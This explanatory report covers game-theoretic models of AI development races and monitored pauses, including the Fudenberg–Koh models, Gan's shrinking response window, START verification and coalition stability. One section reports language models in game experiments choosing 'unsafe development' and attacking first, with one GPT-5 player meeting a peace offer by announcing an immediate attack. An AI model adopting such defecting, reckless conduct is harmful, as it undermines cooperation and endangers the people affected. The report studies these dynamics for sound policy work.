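The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits that comes from racing. If racing made both firms' profits grow five percentage points a year faster, they would prefer to pace only if racing also carried a risk of disaster of more than about 5 percent a year. This demanding condition reflects an assumption that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

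A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens has a higher cutoff for slowing down. If it is in the lead and slows to the threshold for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. Slowing doesn't spare it the profits it loses to its rival's progress, so it slows down only if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples: α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. These values give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Where the hazard grows with the gap, the model uses an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

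| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of a joint race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Only pacing |

Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing is an equilibrium, because pacing firms can then advance faster and have less to gain by racing. Patience also widens this range if the hazard rises during a race, since the worst risks come later.

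### What a record can do when both outcomes are possible

At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms may race even though they would rather pace. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a small lead. If it races from the start, each unit of its current profit is worth 0.345. If it slows to the threshold while its rival catches up, each unit is worth 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and the rival is in the same position.

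A shared record can help here, even if it adds no penalty, by showing each firm that the other has adopted a slower plan and is following it. That may be enough to move both from racing to pacing. Giving firms this assurance is easier than deterring a firm that wants to cheat. But the record doesn't help if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where both firms prefer to race.

When asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

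*Racing to Ruin* presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never start again. If news of a stop travels very slowly, endless racing is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. If news travels faster, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm is tempted to wait until it sees its rival stop.

Each firm may also suspect that the other is a type that never stops racing. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, improving the monitoring can worsen outcomes before it improves them. Once a firm can find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so both may wait. A contract that stops both on the same date, like the matching promises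 to pause on 1 March, would remove the advantage of waiting.

### Capabilities that stay inside the company

AI companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, until it deploys the new model. A firm that secretly races during this time builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then starts racing too, but because both move at top speed, the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a catastrophe occurs.

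With the same values as before, their equations give these limits on how long progress can stay hidden before pacing breaks down:

| Effective hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | In years, if *r* is 10 percent a year | In years, if everything runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 | 1.8 |

These figures are for a hazard that stays constant above the threshold. Pacing survives any lag if the effective hazard is 1.0 or more, and fails even without a lag if it is below 0.5. A few months of secrecy would make little difference in a slow industry, but if profits, risks and discounting all ran ten times as fast, three months of hidden progress could break the agreement when the hazard was only a little above 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their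 internal research.

The model probably understates the risk from secrecy. In it, a firm with a lead earns somewhat higher profits while the lead lasts, but can never shut its rival out. Governments that worry about a breakout fear a different danger, so for them the tolerable lag is the time a breakout takes. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, although real developers could move staff from capabilities to safety during a slowdown.

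### How people behave in a simulated race

The threat of renewed racing depends on people responding to a rival's conduct. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each running a fictional company. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race.

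The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner that had played unsafe could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. In a nine-round race, the average length under the rules, two players who were always unsafe could expect 27 points each at the 60 percent level and 7 at the 90 percent level, while two who were always safe would have had 59 each.

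Much of the temptation to choose an unsafe round comes from the size of the prize. A single unsafe round against an opponent who is always safe wins all 100 points, and at the 60 percent level it raises the expected total from 59 to 103. A real developer that gained half a step on its rival would seldom win so much, so the experiment may overstate how hard restraint is.

Neither of the two predictions the researchers registered in advance came true. Players were no safer at 90 percent than at 60, and their taste for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. A player whose opponent had just played unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of doing the same. The link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs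 being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, a larger lead was instead associated with an estimated increase in unsafe play.

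The experiment gives moderate support to the idea that people respond to a rival's racing by racing themselves, but no evidence on whether inspection would get them to hold back again. Every player saw the opponent's moves after each round, nobody could make a promise, and a setback hurt only the winner. Company boards and governments also have advisers, months to think and much more at stake than the £2 in the experiment.

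### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared 60 records of play from each model with the human data.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
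| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average but responds much less to its opponent. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in predictions for people, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A player that hardly reacts when its rival races cannot deter the rival from racing, even if its own play is moderate on average. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent.

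A line in the prompt could matter more than all of this. Pham and colleagues told models about their company executive's attitude to risk, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an AI system would do under a real developer's instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent. Larger models would probably do better, but Pham and colleagues did not give that test to the seven models in the comparison.

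*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between companies' models, and warns that certifying AI agents by their capabilities would not show whether they cooperate. That would matter if developers used such agents to negotiate or monitor an agreement.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested a game closer to a breakout. In each period a model either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game, so the victim cannot retaliate later. The best outcome is to attack alone, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) played 320 games in total.

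| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |

The last row matches the argument about known end dates. Models often reasoned backwards from the tenth period, and 60 of the 80 games with a known length ended in the first period. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks also came in the first period, so the models hardly ever built up trust and then broke it.

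Being able to send messages made players attack less, even though the messages were not binding. In one game, a GPT-5 player proposed that players announce any attack a round in advance, like the month's notice developers could give before letting a hardware commitment lapse. But another GPT-5 player responded to an offer of peace by saying it would attack immediately.

Chupilkin does not claim that the results carry over to states, and the percentages depend heavily on which models took part. Across all versions, 96 percent of GPT-5 games ended in an attack. The Claude model never attacked in two-player games of unknown length, with or without messages, but all its games ended in an attack when it knew the game would last ten periods.

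## How long a monitored pause can hold

The threat of renewed racing deters a secret advance only if the other side discovers it in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how much time two rival states would have and how that time changes while they pause together. The follower's AI is six months behind the leader's. Both states stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. They plan to pause for 36 months, starting when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

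### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

A follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up with a leader that halts. Some of its progress comes from its own research and some from learning what the leader has already worked out. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower slows down.

Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and learning closes a fixed share *b* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

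*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*b* months, where *u* = *bG*/*a*

The ratio *u* is the follower's rate of learning divided by the rate of its own research, both measured at the moment of the halt. With a gap of 100 points, *a* = 3.4 points a month and *b* = 13.3 percent of the remaining gap a month, *u* is 3.9. The follower starts out gaining 3.4 + 13.3 = 16.7 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But learning slows as the gap narrows, so catching up takes ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind and gaining only 7.5 a month.

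Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Both figures are judgments, and nobody has measured how much a follower learns from a leader. In the full model, where growing computing power and better AI also speed up research, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

With these inputs, the leader could pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, for example through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it to 13.3 months.

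A joint pause can last longer and removes more of the danger. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A joint pause lowers this to 27 percent if it lasts 12 months, 7 percent if it lasts 24, and 2.3 percent if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field thereby ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

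### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Gan's agreement game has five steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*. This is the average number of times per month that monitoring would turn up proof of a secret advance.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring, then either pauses or secretly advances.
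4. If only one country advances, proof may turn up at any moment. It is useful only during the response window, the time the other country has to act.
5. After a timely finding, the other country can restart its own programme.

The payoffs are the ones in Gan's original table, before subtracting the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Country that advances | Country that pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | – | 2.5 |
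| One advances and the other finds out in time | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One advances and the other finds out too late | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | – |

Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter. If the response window lasts *w* months, a cheater escapes timely discovery with probability e^(−*mw*). As in the single-round game, cheating does not pay once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. The chance of escape can therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, which requires

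*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough to accept. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that:

27*m* ≤ 1.5, or *m* ≤ 0.0556

Monitoring can both deter cheating and be worth its cost if 0.383/*w* is no greater than 0.0556, which means the response window *w* must be at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

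At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and deterrence requires 0.0319 findings a month. Each country gives up 0.86 and keeps 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. A pause is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because both countries will still advance if each expects the other to.

Monitoring at the deterrence threshold gives weak protection if a country cheats anyway. It exposes only about 32 percent of breakouts in time, so 68 percent would succeed. The average wait for a finding is 31 months. Holding the success rate to 10 percent would require 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain of 1.5 from the pause. Even if each country spent that entire gain on monitoring, they would catch only 49 percent of breakouts in time. The threshold is suited to a rival that weighs costs and benefits as the model does. It gives little protection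 against a government that misjudges its chances or wants the lead for reasons outside the payoff table.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster.

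| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the countries gain from pausing. In month 24 they could still buy enough monitoring, but each would end up with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

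An outside observer would see nothing wrong, because the follower would be exactly as far behind as on the first day. Gan concludes that the visible capability gap is a poor measure of how much time a country has to respond.

A fixed standard for inspectors would fail for the same reason. Suppose the agreement requires them to discover any breakout within a year, which is just fast enough at the beginning. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before that. The agreement would need a detection deadline that gets shorter over time, or an earlier date for restarting.

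### What moves the date

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
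| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the pause can hold until month 31.8. A breakout begun after that would not have time to succeed before the planned restart in month 36.

In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, but an agreement could require it to match the leader's safety research. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so a response window of 5.44 months is enough. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the pause could still hold longer as long as the total cost rose by less than 27 percent.

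Time spent restarting shortens the response window, so the rules on leaving the agreement matter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members should be free to respond before an outsider finishes building one. But four months would be far too long for a country that had caught its rival cheating. With that delay, Gan's example would require a catch-up time of 10.9 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 4. The notice period should therefore not apply after a proven violation.

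### Rivals closer to equal

The follower in the main example keeps up mainly by learning from the leader. Its own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. A follower that relies more on its own research catches up faster, because that research, unlike learning, does not slow as the gap closes. If learning supplies 41 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81 percent, the pause can hold only until month 2.5.

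A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs just 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and a pause could at least begin. Cheaper monitoring therefore makes an agreement between unequal rivals last longer, and can make one possible between near equals.

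If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead and leaves no time to respond. A pause can then work only if a small lead is harmless. Gan measures a decisive lead in months of full-speed progress, counted from the start of the pause. If six months of progress is decisive, the pause cannot start. If the threshold is 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

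The date also depends on what each country expects from a race. In the main example, each expects to get half of the control over the future that a race would decide. If the leader expects to get 55 percent, the follower gains less from pausing and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

### How far to trust the dates

The shrinking window follows from the growth of computing power, but the exact months depend on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the simulations, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, so the follower would not believe its threat to restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, and the pause can hold until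 month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

The cost of monitoring in the game covers resources but not the harm from exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. If inspection also did each country 0.5 of harm, as the sealed device did in the earlier example, each would spend at most 1.0 on monitoring. The window would then have to be at least 10.3 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 6.

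Findings in the game are always true. If there were instead a 10 percent chance that a false finding would drive two honest countries back to racing, a joint pause would be worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35. The shortest workable window would rise to about 9.8 months, and the limit would come at around month 8. Cheap monitoring may therefore be a poor choice if it raises more false alarms.

The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for all 36 months overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that milestone matters, the leader has much less to fear from the follower's breakout. The model fits a world in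 which even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because a country could use it to launch a crippling cyberattack.

Gan also evaluates each review date separately and assumes that a pause delivers its full value once both countries comply. If the two governments could foresee the agreement failing in month 19, they might value it less in month 12, and one might cheat early. The argument about known end dates supports the same conclusion. But Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier by giving each country more to lose. The game does not show which effect is stronger, and it leaves out any third country that might advance during the pause.

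### Plan A's five years

Under Plan A, the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. That is 60 months, more than three times as long as a pause can hold in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough, because the pause in Plan A comes at a higher level of capability and its inspectors would have had years of practice by then.

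In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because the computing power available to a cheater keeps growing. Plan A's control over new chips could slow that shrinking or even stop it. If every new chip goes to an inspected data centre, a secret project has only the chips it hid at the start. The project would still benefit from better algorithms. A government could also seize its declared chips and race openly, but the other side would quickly find out about the seizure.

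The two analyses also disagree about how fast a small project can advance. In Gan's analysis, a follower with research worth 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power catches up in a year, whereas *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade. Most of the difference comes from the projects' goals. Gan's follower only has to pass a stationary rival six months ahead, and it can use that rival's knowledge while its own computing power grows. Plan A's hidden project has to reach a decisive strategic advantage. A government that worries about being overtaken will find a five-year pause far too long, while one that worries only about a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage may consider it safe.

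Plan A could also shrink the United States' lead over China, which Finke puts at around seven months. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan calls for total research transparency, which would help China catch up. If transparency erased the lead, the pause would have to hold in Gan's equal-rivals case, where even a small secret advance puts the cheater ahead.

Politics may end a pause before computing power does. *Introducing Plan A* says the biggest risk of moving too slowly is that the deal will collapse, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, the chance within five years would be about 28 percent. *A short summary of AI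 2040* adds that a failed pause could restart the race in worse geopolitical conditions than before.

A short pause may not be enough, however. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one commenter proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips instead of algorithms, and guessed that this could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Gan's model supports restricting chips, since slower growth in computing power keeps the response window open longer. But it can't be used to check the estimate of 15 to 30 years, because it leaves out improvements in algorithms during the pause.

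### Timely warning under START

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations by the other side in time to offset the threat. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) gives almost the same definition. A treaty can meet this standard even if inspectors miss small violations.

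START had a wide margin for error. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and *Verifying START* argued that with such large retaliatory forces, only large-scale cheating would matter. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have stopped the other side from retaliating. Two countries pausing AI development have no equivalent margin, unless a breakout needs a long lead to be decisive. Without that margin, they would need earlier warning of smaller violations.

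The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) reported that American agencies could count missiles in fixed silos with virtual certainty, but that their ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage was questionable. The director of central intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for undeployed missiles, though he judged that the Soviets had no large programme to hide several hundred or more. Undeclared chips pose a similar problem.

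START's negotiators also accepted weaker monitoring when stronger monitoring required too large a concession. The United States had wanted permanent monitors at the factories that made solid rocket motors, which would have made hidden mobile missiles harder to build. It dropped this demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. Gan's second condition describes this kind of limit, except that here the United States stood to lose military freedom instead of money.

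The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the committee that the cheating scenarios had little military significance, but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee would have preferred them to set a number before the intelligence agencies worked out how Russia might cheat. An AI pause needs such a number even more, because Gan's result for equal rivals ranges from no agreement to almost two years, depending on how large a lead is decisive. The committee also acknowledged that its confidence in START rested largely on the collapse of the Soviet Union. In its view, the same gaps in monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive.

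## Agreements among many developers

A pause between the two leading countries can fail if a third keeps developing AI. In late 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Bringing in more parties would solve this problem, but each has a reason to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint.

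### Why a stable coalition can be small

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. Economists later applied them to environmental treaties.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Barrett gives an example with five countries that applies equally well to five equal AI developers. Each developer that holds back loses 4 and makes all five safer, which is worth 3 to each of them, including itself.

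| Developers holding back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

Suppose the members of a coalition decide together what to do and always keep their word. A coalition of all five developers is not stable, because a member that leaves gets 12 instead of 11. The other four keep holding back, since that gives them 8 each and racing would give them 0. A member of a coalition of four or three also gains 1 by leaving.

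The departures stop at two members. If one of them left, the other would race rather than hold back alone, and both would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join, because it gets 6 by staying out and 5 by joining. The stable coalition therefore has two members, and the five developers get 22 in total instead of a possible 55.

In this version of Barrett's model, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of holding back divided by its benefit to each developer. Raising the cost in the example makes the coalition larger but less valuable:

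| Cost of holding back | Members of the stable coalition | Payoff to each if all five held back |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 5 | 2 |

All five cooperate only when cooperation brings little benefit. Barrett reaches the same conclusion about treaties among all the world's countries. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the standard models usually produce coalitions of two or three countries. Larger coalitions can form when countries differ, but mainly among countries that contribute little. Similarly, many of an AI treaty's signatories could be states that train no frontier models.

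Members that think ahead can do better. A member that leaves a coalition of four gets 9 instead of 8 at first. But a coalition of three is not stable, so another member would leave too, and the first to leave would end up with 6. If the members foresee this, all four stay, although the fifth developer still has no reason to join.

The records and inspections described in earlier sections can keep members honest, but they give outsiders no reason to join. In the example, only two developers sign even though members never cheat.

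*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) repeats an older argument that the temptation to race grows with the number of developers when the gain from defecting is fixed and each developer bears only a share of the harm. If a developer gains 3 by racing and causes 10 of harm, split equally among all developers, one of two developers bears 5 and holds back, while one of five bears 2 and races. This describes economic damage well, because developers can share it, but a catastrophe that kills everyone harms each developer fully, however many there are.

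Such a catastrophe would also change the five-developer example. If a single racing developer can cause the disaster, restraint is worthless unless all five hold back. When one leaves, the other four each get −4 by holding back and 0 by racing, so they race, and the leaver's payoff drops from 11 to 0. A coalition of five is now stable. But a single developer that thinks the danger is imaginary can leave everyone with 0 by refusing to join. An agreement on superintelligence may therefore be less vulnerable to free riders than a climate treaty, but more vulnerable to a single developer that sincerely doubts the danger.

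### Why resuming the race punishes everyone

Two developers can deter each other from cheating by threatening to race again. With five, carrying out that threat also hurts the members that complied. If one cheats and the other four respond by racing, the payoff to each of the four falls from 8 to 0. The cheater knows they would rather tolerate the violation, so the threat doesn't deter cheating.

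A temporary punishment has the same weakness. In the two-party version, a cheater makes amends by holding back for one period while the wronged party races. With the payoffs above, two developers can rely on this, because the wronged one gets 3 during the punishment and only 2 by forgiving immediately. With five developers, each of the four wronged ones still gets 3 during the punishment but would get 11 by forgiving immediately. Barrett proves that no other credible strategy could sustain full cooperation among a larger number of parties.

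A penalty that hurts only the cheater is better. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example from trade. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state. These were due to begin less than a year before the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Members of an AI agreement could similarly stop supplying chips to a cheater while keeping to the agreed limits themselves.

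The penalty must not depend on the cheater's cooperation. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty.

Before the parties can punish anyone, they have to agree on who cheated. Suppose factory records show 20,000 more chips than the parties have declared. In a two-party agreement, an honest party knows that the other has the missing chips, but in a five-party agreement it knows only that one or more of the other four have them. Its intelligence agencies may know more but be unable to convince the other parties without revealing their sources. A company could also train a model in one country using chips that belong to a firm in another, so that each government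 could blame the other.

False alarms also become more common as more parties join. If each honest party has a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in any month, a two-party agreement has one about every 50 months. With five parties the average wait is about 20 months, and with 20 parties it is less than six. A large agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would not last long even if nobody cheated.

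### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out costly

In the five-developer example, a developer outside a coalition of two or more always gets a payoff 1 higher than it would by joining. If the members could lower an outsider's payoff by more than 1, every developer would join.

Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, which lowers every outsider's payoff by 0.4 per member. With two members, an outsider loses only 0.8, so nobody else joins. With three, an outsider loses 1.2, and the other two developers prefer to join. Once all five are in, none wants to leave. The developers could get to three members with an assurance contract that binds nobody until at least three have signed.

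The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade in this way to protect the ozone layer. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, and bans trade between members and non-members in those chemicals and in products containing them. Barrett notes that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to non-member countries and kept selling to members.

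The treaty also rewarded countries for joining. Rich members paid the compliance costs of developing countries, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste restrict trade with outsiders (Shepherd, 2014, *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*).

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had an unusually easy problem. Replacements for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Banning CFCs had such large benefits that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no other country did. A developer that gives up frontier training has no comparable substitute to sell. Barrett also warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible as threats, because they tend to hurt the countries that impose them or provoke retaliation.

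### What members could withhold from outsiders

Members of an AI agreement could deny outsiders new chips, rented computing power and access to their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if breaking safety rules leaves developers worse off than following them, careful developers gain a competitive advantage. Whether members can make outsiders worse off in this way depends on how much the outsiders still need from them.

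Countries outside the agreement would depend little on its members for models. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it is not feasible to stop people from using models that developers have already released for download. Finke estimated in 2026 that the United States led China by around seven months. If China stayed outside the agreement, a country that lost access to American models could switch to Chinese ones and be set back by about that much.

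Even that advantage would shrink during a pause, because members would stop improving their models while outsiders kept working on theirs. Preventing outsiders from learning from unreleased models would matter more, but that depends on the members' security.

Outsiders depend on the members much more for computing power. Even in China, smuggled chips made up about a third of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate.

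Chips are therefore the most effective thing to withhold. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. A coalition that included these suppliers' home countries could cut off almost any outsider from new chips, but the outsider would keep the chips it already had, and members would lose sales. Members could cut off access to rented computing power much faster, but this would not affect outsiders with their own data centres.

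China is the most important outsider, but a chip ban would affect it least. It already makes some AI chips, and smugglers have brought in more despite American export controls. Withholding chips looks better suited to bringing in other countries after the United States and China have agreed than to forcing either of them to join.

### Terms for non-members in a proposed treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

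The treaty would treat members and outsiders very differently:

- **Chips:** The coalition would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to non-members. It would also normally refuse to let non-members buy the machines that make AI chips.
- **Cloud and model access:** Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries and use members' models. The coalition could cut off both if necessary.
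- **Force:** If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its work, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Except in an emergency, they would have to try measures such as sanctions first.
- **Leaving:** A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Members could still use force against it afterwards.

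The last rule penalizes leaving, and Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit penalty can enlarge the stable coalition. In the five-developer example, any penalty above 1 would keep all five from leaving. But an exit penalty doesn't encourage outsiders to join, and a government that might have to surrender its chips could hesitate to sign.

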